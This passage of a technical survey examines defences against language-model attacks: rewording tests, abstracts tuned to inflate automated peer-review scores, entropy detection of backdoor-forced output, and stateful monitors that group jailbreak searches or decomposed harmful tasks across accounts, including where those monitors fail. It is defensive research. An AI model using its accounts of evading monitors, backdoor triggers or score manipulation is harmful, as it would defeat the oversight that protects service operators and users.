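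Rewording each text more times would barely help. Even if unlimited rewordings made it possible to measure exactly how much each text gained from its wording, 8% of the honest nine-point descriptions would have gained as much as the seller's.

### Which attacks the test can detect

The test is informative when an attack depends on its exact wording and harmless prompts give stable answers when reworded. GCG is the clearest case. The test should also work on some fluent paraphrases, if the attacker's search found a phrasing that the model narrowly fails to refuse. It also works on a brand-steering prompt that changes the answers much more than ordinary rewording does.

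An attack that relies on framing can survive rewording because a faithful paraphrase keeps the frame. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) tested SmoothLLM as a detector on Guanaco 13B, an older open-weight model. SmoothLLM's AUROC was only 0.56 on two templates that tell the model it is in a special developer mode, but 0.91 on one that dictates how the answer should begin. All three templates are readable text, so fluency alone doesn't determine whether an attack survives.

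A defender can improve the chance of breaking an attack by searching for a change to the prompt that works. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) searches for a disturbance to the model's internal representation of the prompt that makes the model refuse, and flags the prompt if it finds one within a fixed budget. For black-box models, it converts such disturbances into replacement words and tries several altered prompts. A longer search also makes the model more likely to refuse a harmless prompt, so the defender has to measure false positives with the same search budget.

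Rewording a prompt cannot detect a harmful request that the model answers however someone phrases it. All the reworded versions get similar answers, as they would for a harmless prompt, so a prompt that passes the test may still be an attack.

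## Signals in the model's response

A reply classifier such as Anthropic's can catch a harmful answer, but when a text is tuned to score well, the reply is only a score and perhaps some comments. Researchers have studied this case most closely in automated peer review, where a language model reads a scientific paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, and rates it. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI conference AAAI tested machine-written reviews in its official process for 2026, and that another, ICLR, used an AI system in 2025 to give reviewers feedback.

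### Tuning an abstract to an automated reviewer

Kaneko tested whether rewording only a paper's abstract could raise its rating. The test used 128 papers for each of five AI conferences, all of them public manuscripts that were in the conference's format but had not been accepted there. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed the papers using each conference's official instructions.

In each of 32 rounds, an attacking model wrote eight paraphrases of the abstract, and the reviewer scored the paper eight times with each one. The attacking model saw the average scores before writing the next eight. Kaneko counts 2,048 queries per paper (32 × 8 × 8), which would be conspicuous if the attacker sent them to the conference's own system.

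The attack discarded any paraphrase whose meaning differed too much from the original's, according to an automatic similarity score, or whose perplexity was more than 1.2 times the original's. A perplexity filter on submissions would therefore catch few of them. The table shows the average ratings. The ranges cover five attacking models, some of which Kaneko tested both with and without the full paper.

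| Conference and scale | Original | Ordinary paraphrase | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR (0–10) | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.2–6.4 |
| AAAI (1–8) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.4–5.7 |
| NeurIPS (1–6) | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.9–4.8 |
| ICML (1–5) | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0–3.7 |

ICLR publishes its human reviews, so Kaneko could compare automated ratings with human ones. The automated reviewers scored the original papers 0.4 points lower than people had, on average, but scored the attacked versions roughly one to two points higher. A conference that also uses human reviewers could look for such gaps, but many honest papers would show them too, because automated and human reviewers often disagree.

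### What changed in the reviews

Kaneko then compared the comments on each original paper with those on its attacked version. Where the score had risen more, the perplexity of the comments had also risen slightly. Their sentiment, measured with the general-purpose classifier SiEBERT, barely changed with the score. The comments also became less similar in meaning to those on the original papers. Kaneko suggests that a defender could monitor the perplexity of reviews or look for reviews whose tone doesn't match the score.

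A third lead comes from Kaneko's test of paraphrasing as a defence. Having a model paraphrase the attacked abstract again before the review removed part of the gain in score. Paraphrasing randomly chosen paragraphs from the rest of the paper also lowered the score, though by less, and the effect grew as the number of paragraphs rose from one to ten.

None of these signals provides a working detector yet. Kaneko reports trends across many papers but no threshold, detection rate or false-positive rate. The perplexity and sentiment results are also ratios between the review of the attacked paper and the review of the original. The conference receives only the attacked version, so it can't calculate these ratios. A slight rise in perplexity would be hard to see among reviews of unattacked papers, which already differ in topic, length and severity.

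The comparison also lacks benign paraphrases. An author who makes an abstract clearer may raise the score and change the comments, so the same trends might appear after any successful revision. Kaneko also doesn't report how the paraphrasing defence affects papers that weren't attacked. This matters particularly for the random paragraphs, which the attack had not changed. Kaneko's explanation is that the attack relies on specific wording in a specific context, which rewording nearby text could disturb. But machine paraphrasing might also lower the scores of honest papers with similar ratings.

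### Comparing the score with the comments

A mismatch between tone and score looks like the most practical of the three leads, because the defender can check for it using only the review, without the original paper. The defender could use honest reviews to learn which scores usually go with which comments, then flag papers that score much higher than is usual for comments like theirs.

A review's score and comments normally go together. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models review 504 ICLR submissions, each rewritten in several styles. The score correlated strongly (r = 0.81) with the share of positive comments.

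At that correlation, the comments explain about 66% of the variation in ratings. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the errors in predicting them from the comments have a standard deviation of about 0.59 points. If those errors are normally distributed, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would catch about half of attacks that add 1.4 points to the rating and leave the comments unchanged.

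That estimate is probably too generous. The six reviewers' average ratings ranged from about 3.6 for GPT-5.5 to 8.0 for Qwen3 VL. If the correlation pools all six, part of it may only reflect that lenient models write kinder comments and give higher scores. A conference would use a single model, and the comments might predict the score less well within one model.

The comments may also become more favorable as the score rises. Yang and colleagues ran an attack that went beyond paraphrasing. It could rewrite the introduction, related work section and discussion, and add new discussion, but could not change the experiments or results. According to a separate model's comparison of the reviews before and after each round of edits, praise grew stronger in 86% of rounds and criticism grew milder in 68%. Only 15.8% of the rounds that raised the score also brought harsher criticism, so a detector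 that flags high scores with severe comments would miss most of them.

The results differ partly because Kaneko's search used only the score, while Yang and colleagues also required the comments to improve and rejected revisions that raised the score but made the criticism much worse. When they reran Kaneko's attack on Claude Sonnet 4, the comments also became slightly more favourable. SiEBERT classifies text as positive or negative, so it may have missed small changes in reviews, which always contain some of each.

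Yang and colleagues describe one paper whose rating rose from 3 to 6 although its experiments stayed the same. The first review criticised it for using only two datasets. The revised paper called them "complementary data regimes", and the next review repeated that phrase as a strength. A defender could look for reviews that repeat a paper's praise of itself, but honest authors also describe their work favourably, and a reviewer that copies from one paper will probably copy from theirs too.

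### Using the defender's own paraphrase as the reference

A conference that doesn't have the original abstract can run the rewording test with its own paraphrase of the submitted abstract instead. It can compare the scores, perplexity and content of the two reviews.

A paraphrase is an imperfect substitute for the original paper, because paraphrasing removed only part of the gain in Kaneko's test. The two reviews will therefore tend to differ less than reviews of the attacked paper and the original would. Perplexity changed only slightly even between the attacked paper and the original, so the score is the better measure.

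Scores also vary when the paper stays the same. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each of their six reviewer models rate ten papers ten times each, on a scale from 1 to 10. The standard deviation between repeated ratings was about 0.5 points for four of the models, 0.85 for GLM 4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Suppose an attack has raised a paper's score from 4.6 to 6.0, and the conference's paraphrase removes half of that gain, or 0.7 points. The table shows how often the conference would detect the drop at a false-positive rate of 1% if the reviewer's inconsistency were the only other source of variation.

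| Standard deviation between repeated ratings | Reviews of each version | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 68% |
| 1.24 | 1 | 3% |
| 1.24 | 8 | 12% |

A conference could detect many such attacks by getting 16 reviews of each paper from a consistent reviewer, but even 16 reviews from an inconsistent reviewer would leave most attacks undetected.

The paraphrase can also change the scores of honest papers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that all six reviewers gave lower scores when a rewrite made the authors sound less certain, for example by adding "may" or "appears to". Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the confident version above the acceptance threshold and the cautious version below it for 21% of papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%. If the conference's paraphrasing model tends to hedge, honest papers will lose points and look like attacks. Rewriting papers in styles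 associated with native and non-native English changed scores much less.

### Low-rated papers rise and high-rated papers fall

The effect of rewording also depends on a paper's initial score. *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (Chen, Zeng et al., 2026) rewrote the abstracts of 300 ICLR papers in six ways, such as using more complex language, overstating the contribution or stressing how hard the work had been. It tested seven automated reviewers, including general models and systems built for reviewing. Most types of rewrite slightly lowered the average score.

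The researchers divided the papers by whether the original had scored above or below that reviewer's average. After being rewritten in more complex language, the low-rated papers gained between 0.13 and 0.73 points on average, depending on the reviewer, and the high-rated ones lost between 0.07 and 0.53. Across all 42 combinations of reviewer and rewrite, the high-rated group's average score always fell, and the low-rated group's rose in 41.

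Chen and colleagues conclude that low-rated papers are more vulnerable to manipulation. They set the reviewers to always give the same output for the same text, and argue that this rules out regression to the mean from repeated random measurement. This setting removes random variation between runs, but a paper's score can still be high or low partly by chance because of how the paper happens to be worded.

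Some of the pattern that Chen and colleagues found could come from regression to the mean, as well as from the limits at the ends of the scale that they mention themselves. In a pool of equally good papers, suppose each would score 5 with half of its possible wordings and 6 with the other half. Rewording would then lower the papers that start at 6 by half a point on average and raise those that start at 5 by the same amount, even though all of them are equally vulnerable.

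Whatever the cause, honest papers' high scores tend to fall after rewording, so the conference needs a comparison group of honest papers with similar scores, as with the nine-point bottle descriptions. Chen and colleagues' rewrites were meant to impress the reviewer, so a conference would still need to measure how much its own neutral paraphrases lower honest papers' scores. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) tested 4,200 rewritten versions of 120 papers and found that the effect of rhetoric depends on the reviewer, the score range and how strict the evaluation is, so a threshold set for one reviewer may not suit another.

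The same pattern may have inflated Kaneko's results, because Kaneko used only papers that the automated reviewer had given less than half of the maximum score. Some of these had probably scored low by chance, through their wording or the particular run, and any new abstract would have helped them. This may explain why ordinary paraphrasing raised the ICLR average from 4.2 to 4.6. The gain over ordinary paraphrases, 0.6 to 1.8 points, is a fairer measure of the attack than the gain over the originals.

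Gains were smaller in tests on other papers. Yang and colleagues reran the attack after excluding papers with very low scores, and the average score rose by 0.46 points on Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.27 on Sonnet 4.5. Chen and colleagues tried a shorter version on 93 papers that they had not selected for low scores, using three specialised reviewers. The first paraphrase lowered the average score by 0.04 to 0.19 points, while the best of ten raised it by 0.36 to 0.74. So a typical paraphrase did not raise these papers' scores, and the gain came from generating several and picking the best.

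Smaller gains are harder to detect. If an attack adds 0.46 points and the conference's paraphrase removes half of that, the expected drop is 0.23 points. If repeated ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 and each version gets eight reviews, the test would catch about 8% of such attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Detecting forced output by its low entropy

Some detectors use the probabilities the model assigns to tokens as it generates its response. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. It is high when many tokens are plausible and close to zero when the model is almost certain of one.

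*DualSentinel* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy to detect attacks that force a model to produce a text chosen by the attacker. In a backdoor attack, a developer trains the model to produce the text whenever a secret trigger phrase appears in the prompt. In another kind of attack, someone inserts an instruction to output the text. The defender needs no access to the model's internal activity, but the interface must return the probabilities of the most likely tokens (the top 20 in the tests).

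The detector first rescales those probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the k most likely tokens have rescaled probabilities q₁ to qₖ, the entropy is

e = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ

For a small example, suppose the interface returns only three tokens, with probabilities 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. They add up to 0.9, so dividing each by 0.9 gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy is

e = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

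Rescaled probabilities of 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005 give an entropy of about 0.06, and 0.999, 0.0005 and 0.0005 give about 0.009. DualSentinel looks for an average entropy of at most 0.01, so the top token's rescaled probability has to be about 0.999 at each step.

Ordinary text contains many tokens that the model predicts with near certainty, such as the word after "the United States of", so a single one is weak evidence of an attack. DualSentinel therefore averages the entropy over the last five tokens and raises a provisional alarm only if the average stays low and stable for six steps in a row, which takes ten tokens. Stable means that each average lies within one standard deviation of the one before it. A shorter stretch also counts if the response ends during it, which lets the detector catch short forced texts.

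Harmless responses sometimes contain long predictable stretches too, such as a well-known saying, so DualSentinel checks each provisional alarm with a second run. It stops the response and runs the prompt again with an added instruction to rephrase the original request creatively. If the prompt is harmless, the model should follow the added instruction and the predictable stretch should disappear. In an attack, the model should produce the forced text again because the trigger or inserted instruction is still in the prompt. DualSentinel confirms an attack only if the low entropy returns.

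The table shows average results for attacks that forced a long sentence. The general instructions come from the Alpaca dataset, and the news articles come from the XSum dataset.

| Model | Detection rate, instructions | False-positive rate, instructions | Detection rate, news | False-positive rate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B and 13B) | 96.7% | 13.2% | 96.5% | 5.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B and 14B) | 96.5% | 5.0% | 99.5% | 4.0% |
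| GPT-4o | 98.0% | 4.8% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.2% | 3.6% | 98.6% | 0.4% |

Pang and colleagues describe the false positives as near zero, which fits the results for the GPT models on news articles but not most of the others. In their tests, the false-positive rate exceeded 14% without the second check, and adding the check cut the rate by at least half.

DualSentinel also improves on an earlier detector, *ConfGuard* (2025), which looks for long runs of high-probability tokens. In the comparison by Pang and colleagues, ConfGuard required ten consecutive tokens with a probability above 99%. It had average false-positive rates of 16 to 33% on the Llama and Qwen tests and caught almost no attacks that forced only a few words. DualSentinel caught 92% of those short attacks on Qwen 2.5, with a false-positive rate of 4.4%.

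DualSentinel adds less than 1% delay on average for ordinary harmless prompts, because most never trigger the second check. The main practical obstacle is that many providers no longer return the token probabilities it needs.

### Why a changed judgement may not lower entropy

Entropy falls in these attacks because the model is reproducing a text that someone else fixed in advance. But a model reviewing a tuned abstract still composes its own summary, praise and criticism, and it can phrase each sentence in many ways, so its response need not contain ten nearly certain tokens in a row.

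The attack has to change the score, but the score may be a single token. Suppose the reviewer gives the original abstract a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 6 with probability 0.3, and the tuned abstract reverses these probabilities. The expected score rises from 4.6 to 5.4, but the entropy is 0.61 in both cases because it doesn't depend on which token has which probability. Even if the model became certain of the 6, that would lower the entropy of only one token, and DualSentinel averages over five.

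Kaneko's results also give no reason to expect low entropy. The perplexity of the reviews rose slightly with the score gain, which suggests that their wording became a little less predictable. Perplexity and entropy can differ because only perplexity depends on which token the model chose, but a review that repeated a fixed text would normally have low values of both under the model that wrote it.

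If an honest-looking phrase caused a provisional alarm, the second check would probably cancel it. In that check, the model rephrases the request instead of reviewing the paper, and an abstract tuned for the review does not affect the rephrasing. DualSentinel would then classify the attack as a harmless prompt with a predictable reply. Pang and colleagues did not test such attacks, so these predictions are based on how the detector works.

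Disguised harmful requests raise a similar difficulty. A jailbroken model usually words its answer as freely as any other reply. Refusals may be more predictable, since models often use stock phrases for them. The long sentence that Pang and colleagues forced their models to produce was an apology for being unable to follow the instruction. A low-entropy detector could therefore flag failed jailbreaks more often than successful ones.

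Entropy can also be a signal when it is measured over the prompt. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) measures the model's uncertainty at each token of the user's message and looks for a sustained departure from a baseline set by the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The method targets attacks that append a tuned passage to an ordinary request, where the entropy may change at the join, but a paraphrase of the whole text has no such join.

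For a scoring system, token probabilities are more useful for measuring the score. If the shop's judge gives the bottle description an 8 with probability 0.4 and a 9 with probability 0.6, the shop can record the weighted average, 8.6, instead of the single score the judge outputs. This removes some of the random variation from the rewording test, so the shop needs fewer repeated scores to measure a drop. If the judge writes comments before the score, the variation caused by those comments remains.

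## Linking repeated queries

A finished paraphrase can look ordinary and get an ordinary response, but the attacker usually had to submit many other versions to find it. Those versions resemble one another because the attacker changes the wording but keeps the meaning, and a search that uses feedback bases new versions on the most successful earlier ones. By the time the seller's bottle description scores 9, the shop may have received dozens of descriptions of the same bottle. A stateful monitor looks for these similar queries.

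### From images to text

Researchers first built stateful monitors for image classifiers. An attacker changes an image slightly, checks the label and repeats until the classifier mislabels a picture that looks unchanged to a person. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) stored each user's recent images as embeddings and measured the average distance from each new image to its nearest neighbours in that user's history. If the distance fell below a threshold, the service cancelled the account. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images. Chen and colleagues judged the monitor by how many accounts an attack would use up, since attackers can open new ones.

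*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) instead compares images across all users. It turns each image into a set of short codes, and nearly identical images share most of their codes. Attacks needed thousands of queries, but Blacklight usually detected them within the first two to six. When the service rejected every query that Blacklight detected, no attack succeeded, even if the attacker kept opening accounts. Such attackers succeeded 78 to 100% of the time against the earlier monitor, which cleared its history after each alarm. Sabolić and colleagues point out that a later attack, designed to evade these monitors, defeated them.

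Li and colleagues left text to future work. Text is harder to monitor than images because a paraphrase can replace every word, whereas a slightly altered image keeps most of its pixels. The monitor therefore has to compare meanings, which embeddings do fairly well. *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) describes a system that reuses stored answers for similar questions, and reports a similarity of about 0.94 out of 1 between "weather India" and "India weather forecast".

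Embeddings can also closely match texts that differ in meaning, such as a question about why something is good and one about why it is bad. *TweakLLM* (Cheema, Aamir and colleagues, 2025) tested a question-matching system on pairs of questions that people had labelled as duplicates or not. With a similarity threshold of 0.70, about 10% of the matches were not duplicates. Raising the threshold to 0.97 cut this to about 3%, but the system then found only about a fifth of the real duplicates.

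Harmless users also repeat each other. Cheema and colleagues stored half of the prompts from each of two collections of real chatbot conversations and compared the other half with them. The share of new prompts that had a stored match with a similarity above 0.8 was 68% in one collection and 40% in the other. A monitor that treated every match as an attack would raise too many false alarms to be useful on such traffic. Image monitors have a milder version of this problem. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that they may flag a series of stills from a security camera.

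Finally, attackers can spread their queries over many accounts. Some companies already do this for distillation, the training of their own model on another model's answers. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced accounts after bans and mixed in unrelated requests from ordinary customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* adds that such networks divide their traffic between Anthropic's own interface and other firms' cloud platforms. A network of 20,000 accounts could run two searches of 9,600 queries each without using any account twice, so a monitor that examines one account at a time would find no search queries to link.

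### How an online monitor groups requests

Brown and colleagues published a monitor in May 2026 that compares requests across accounts as they arrive. They designed it to detect attackers who split a cyberattack across many accounts, but its grouping method can also group reworded versions of the same prompt.

For each request, a language model first rates how suspicious the conversation looks, from 0 to 1. The monitor then converts the conversation to an embedding and compares it with the centre of every existing group, which is the average of the members' embeddings. The comparison uses cosine similarity:

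cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the request's highest similarity to any centre reaches a threshold, the request joins that centre's group and the monitor updates the centre. Otherwise, the request starts a new group.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and three product descriptions arrive in this order:

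| Description | Embedding | Similarity to the bottle group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel bottle | (2, 1, 2) | no group yet | starts the bottle group |
| The same bottle, reworded | (1, 2, 2) | (2 + 2 + 4) / (3 × 3) = 0.89 | joins it |
| Wool scarf | (2, −2, 1) | (3 − 3 + 2) / (2.92 × 3) = 0.23 | starts a second group |

After the reworded request joins the bottle group, the group's centre is (1.5, 1.5, 2), with a length of about 2.92. The monitor compares the scarf request with that centre instead of with each of the two bottle requests. This saves a lot of work on a busy service, which has far fewer groups than past requests.

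The monitor keeps a list of each group's most suspicious requests, leaving out exact duplicates. It calls a reviewing model if the new request is fairly suspicious by itself, or if the group has enough suspicious requests and their highest scores add up to more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 1.8, for example, five requests rated 0.4 could together trigger a review, although none of them would alone. Most requests meet neither condition and are not reviewed.

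The reviewing model reads the new request together with the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it. It is instructed to treat related requests from different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session. This weighting suits attacks divided among accounts, but a defender looking for paraphrase searches should change it, since a user who tries 200 versions in a single session is also running a search.

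### Detection rates and delay

Brown and colleagues mixed simulated attacks on hacking exercises into 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations, mostly from coding agents. They compared the monitor with the same language model judging each conversation alone. They counted an attack as detected if the monitor refused at least one harmful request in it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
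|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Grouping | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 | No grouping | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Grouping | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | No grouping | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Grouping, lower threshold | 85% | 4.3% |
| 100 | No grouping, lower threshold | 85% | 9.0% |

Grouping helps only moderately, and the false-positive rates are far too high for automatic refusals on a service where attacks are rare. Such a service would also have many more than 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, and Brown and colleagues report that grouping helps less as harmless traffic grows.

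The monitor also caught attacks earlier. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the paper's measure of time to detection, which seems to describe the slowest cases, fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. Earlier detection matters because the attacker gets something usable from every step before an alarm.

About 99% of requests took almost no longer than with the ordinary monitor. The remaining requests had to wait for the reviewing model.

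The closest evidence on paraphrasing comes from a test in which six people spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. To Brown and colleagues' surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack across sessions and user IDs. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity from other sessions accumulated, but more activity within one conversation helped only at first. Most of these jailbreaks presented harmful work as routine code review or debugging, so they were not all paraphrases of one prompt.

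### Linking fragments that share a purpose

Grouping queries by similarity works for rewordings because they keep the original query's meaning. It works less well when an attacker splits a harmful project into questions that have little in common. For example, ransomware needs a script that goes through every folder on a disk and a routine that encrypts a file. Both are ordinary programs, and their embeddings may be far apart.

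Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, published a monitor in April that learns to link such fragments. They collected about 8,700 harmful goals and had three language models split them into harmless-looking questions. They then trained an embedding model to bring the fragments of each goal together. For a harmful query with embedding z and another fragment of the same goal with embedding p, the training tries to reduce

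loss = −ln( exp(z·p/τ) / Σ exp(z·q/τ) )

The sum covers every other query q in the training batch, including p. All these embeddings have length 1, so z·p is the cosine similarity. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss responds to similarity. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the batch also contains two harmless queries, each with a similarity of 0.2 to z. If the two fragments have a similarity of 0.3, the loss is about 0.55. If training raises that similarity to 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.005.

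During training, each group also includes the original harmful goal. A fragment about folders and one about encryption may have little in common, but both relate to ransomware, so including the goal helps the model connect them. Training uses harmless queries only to push harmful ones away from them. It never pulls harmless queries together, because that could squeeze many kinds of ordinary questions into a small region close to the attacks.

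The same three models also split about 250,000 harmless tasks into fragments. These play the role of benign paraphrases.

TwinGate first uses an untrained copy of an embedding model to check whether a new query nearly repeats an earlier one. If it does, TwinGate reuses the earlier decision, so that the many people who ask the same harmless question aren't blocked. Otherwise, the trained model compares the query with every stored query, and TwinGate blocks it if at least one is close enough. The reuse rule is a drawback for detecting a paraphrase search, because the defender wants to notice near-repeats.

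TwinGate blocked at least one fragment of more than 76% of attacks whose goals were absent from training, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. A monitor that reads a fixed window of recent queries had a false-positive rate above 10%. In one test, TwinGate's first block came on average between the second and third fragment, so the attacker had already received one or two answers. Requiring three close matches instead of one would have delayed the block and cut the detection rate from 77% to 51%.

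Blocking one fragment does not always stop an attack, because the attacker can try another. Sun and colleagues therefore ran an automated attacker against the system, which cut the attacker's success rate from 99% to 9%. Failed attempts helped the defence, since each stayed in the store and made related fragments easier to recognise. When another language model paraphrased every fragment first, the success rate rose only to 16%.

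The researchers also tested whether TwinGate depended on the style of a particular splitting model. When they left one of the three models out of the training data and tested only on its fragments, detection was slightly weaker. The check is useful but fairly easy, because the excluded model was a version of Qwen 3 and another version remained in training.

### Testing grouping against iterative rewording

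In November 2026, Sabolić and colleagues tested whether grouping similar queries could stop a search for a jailbreak. They built their own version of Brown and colleagues' monitor, with a similarity threshold of 0.6. When a group reaches five queries, GPT-5.6 Terra checks a sample of them to determine whether together they form an attack. If so, the system blocks every later query that joins the group, whereas the original monitor makes a separate decision about each request.

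One attack was the version of PAIR that needs only a yes or no from the classifier. The other was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an evolutionary search that also needs only a yes or no and could make up to 250,000 queries per goal.

| | Classifier alone | With grouping |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, attack success rate | 80% | 9% |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking, attack success rate | 77% | 0% |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 0.35% | 3.5% |

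PAIR's successes fell from 28 to 3 out of 35 goals, and Boundary Point Jailbreaking's fell from 27 to none. A true success rate of up to about 8% could still produce zero successes on 35 goals, but the drops are far too large to be chance. The searches failed because they lost their feedback. Once the system had blocked a group, it gave every new version in that group the same refusal, whether or not the wording had improved.

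But false alarms rose tenfold. On a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day, the number blocked would rise from 3,500 to 35,000. Blocking a group also blocks honest users whose queries happen to be similar, and a threshold of 0.6 is low enough to group queries from many unrelated people. A defender could reduce this harm by sending later queries in a suspicious group to a careful classifier instead of refusing them. Sabolić and colleagues suggest improving the instructions given to the model that judges the groups.

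The success rates may also make the defense look better than it is. The researchers measured them without any harmless traffic, so the model judged groups containing only attack queries. Both attacks varied the text in front of the harmful request instead of paraphrasing the request itself. Boundary Point Jailbreaking also altered some of the request's characters during the search. The queries were therefore probably more similar to each other than full paraphrases would be. When Sabolić and colleagues let the attackers adapt to the grouping, the attacks succeeded on most goals.

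A monitor can also look for queries that nearly got through. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* describes boundary detection, a method that flags accounts that send many images the classifier scores as almost equally likely to belong to two categories. A text service could similarly count how many of an account's prompts score close to its guard classifier's threshold. Honest users who work on sensitive subjects would also send such prompts, so the defender would need to measure the false-positive rate for these users specifically.

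### Learning from each refused version

A defender can use an attacker's repeated queries to strengthen the defence during the attack. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) puts a small language model in front of the target to rewrite every prompt. Whenever the target refuses a prompt, the system treats that prompt as harmful and trains the small model to make refusals of similar prompts more likely. It updates the small model every five prompts, mixing in older harmless and harmful examples to keep the model from forgetting how to handle them.

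Training on a hundred versions of one prompt pushes the small model in nearly the same direction each time, so it could become very good at refusing that prompt but worse at everything else. To prevent this, the researchers keep only 1% of the part of each update that points in the same direction as recent updates, and leave the rest unchanged.

In one test, Llama Guard judged the attack successful 67% of the time with no defence, 40% with the rewriting model alone and 23% when that model kept learning. The attack prompts had apparently been tuned in advance against the undefended target, so the test doesn't show how well the method disrupts a live search. If the target mistakenly refuses a harmless question, the next update also makes refusals of similar questions more likely.

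### Searches in which every version is harmless

Brown and colleagues' and Sabolić and colleagues' systems use models to review groups of queries for harmful requests. A hundred versions of the bottle description contain no harmful requests, so a reviewing model would correctly allow the group. The shop therefore has to treat the number of versions as the warning sign.

If half of the remaining honest sellers stop after each version, refusing to score an eleventh would inconvenience about 1 in 1,000 of them. For a seller who tries random wordings, the best of ten will score on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the best of a hundred. The limit therefore removes much of the advantage of trying many wordings, without requiring the shop to decide who is cheating.

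The shop would have to recognise when differently worded descriptions refer to the same product, preferably across accounts. But several honest sellers may offer the same bottle, and their descriptions will be similar too. A shared limit would count each seller's revisions against the others.

### When there is no trail

An attacker who searches on a different model and sends the target only the result leaves no series of queries to detect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their image monitor cannot, by definition, detect such attacks, and suggest combining it with a defence designed to stop them. Kaneko's reworded abstracts also worked on other reviewers, so a conference might receive one ordinary submission after a search of 2,048 queries. Anyone can run such a search at home on an open-weight model. The result may work less well on the real target, but the attacker can test a few candidates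 there without sending more queries than an honest user.

An attacker who spreads queries across many accounts poses a different problem, because the target receives the queries but may be unable to connect them. If the queries are disguised versions of a harmful request, the target can still group them by their shared meaning, which honest users' requests rarely have. Spreading queries across accounts matters much more when honest users send the same queries as the attacker.

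*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., August 2026) studies this case using harmful tasks that an attacker splits into permissible requests. Its central argument compares two situations in which a service receives the same requests from the same accounts in the same order. Three of the accounts belong to an attacker who combines the answers in the first situation, and to three unrelated people in the second. A monitor that uses only the requests and account records has to make the same decisions in both. Better language models, embeddings or summaries don't help, because they would produce the same output in each situation.

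The argument also applies to tuned texts. If fifty accounts each submit one description of the same bottle, they may belong to fifty competing sellers or to one seller searching for a description that scores well. In practice, the two cases would seldom produce the same set of descriptions, because later versions in a search tend to copy whatever scored well earlier. The shop may therefore have some statistical evidence of a search, but it cannot be certain.

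Such evidence is most useful when honest users mostly return to established accounts and attack requests come from new ones, because the defender can then treat new accounts more strictly. If honest users also often use new accounts, any rule that stops more attacks also blocks more honest users. Sun and colleagues show that even in the first case, this approach fails once attackers can retry after being blocked.

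One study tested ten monitoring policies on 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of work that the attacker needed. The policies were allowed to block at most 1% of those honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every policy either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks, including one that was given exact information about which piece of work each request would supply. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

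The defender therefore needs information or controls beyond the requests. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable ways of linking identities, costs for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers. The shop could ask each seller for a business registration number, which would make it expensive to open fifty accounts. This requirement would also shut out some honest people who sell from home, and the shop would have to store more personal information.

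### Storage and privacy

Embeddings take little space. One with 384 numbers, the size that Cheema and colleagues used, needs 768 bytes at two bytes per number, so a million prompts need less than a gigabyte. It is harder to search them quickly enough to decide before the model answers. TwinGate keeps its embeddings in GPU memory. With four GPUs, it handled more than 1,700 queries a second and made 99% of its decisions in less than 0.3 seconds. One 40-gigabyte GPU could hold about 6 million past requests. With 7 million, the slowest 1% of decisions took more than 0.84 seconds.

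Six million requests are six days of traffic for a service that receives a million prompts a day, but only 100 minutes for one that receives 1,000 a second. A larger service has to add hardware or discard more of its history. Blacklight assumes that the defender will clear the history every day or two. TwinGate instead merges similar old queries into one entry. Its detection stayed almost as good when the number of stored entries was 25% of the number of requests, but weakened noticeably at 15%.

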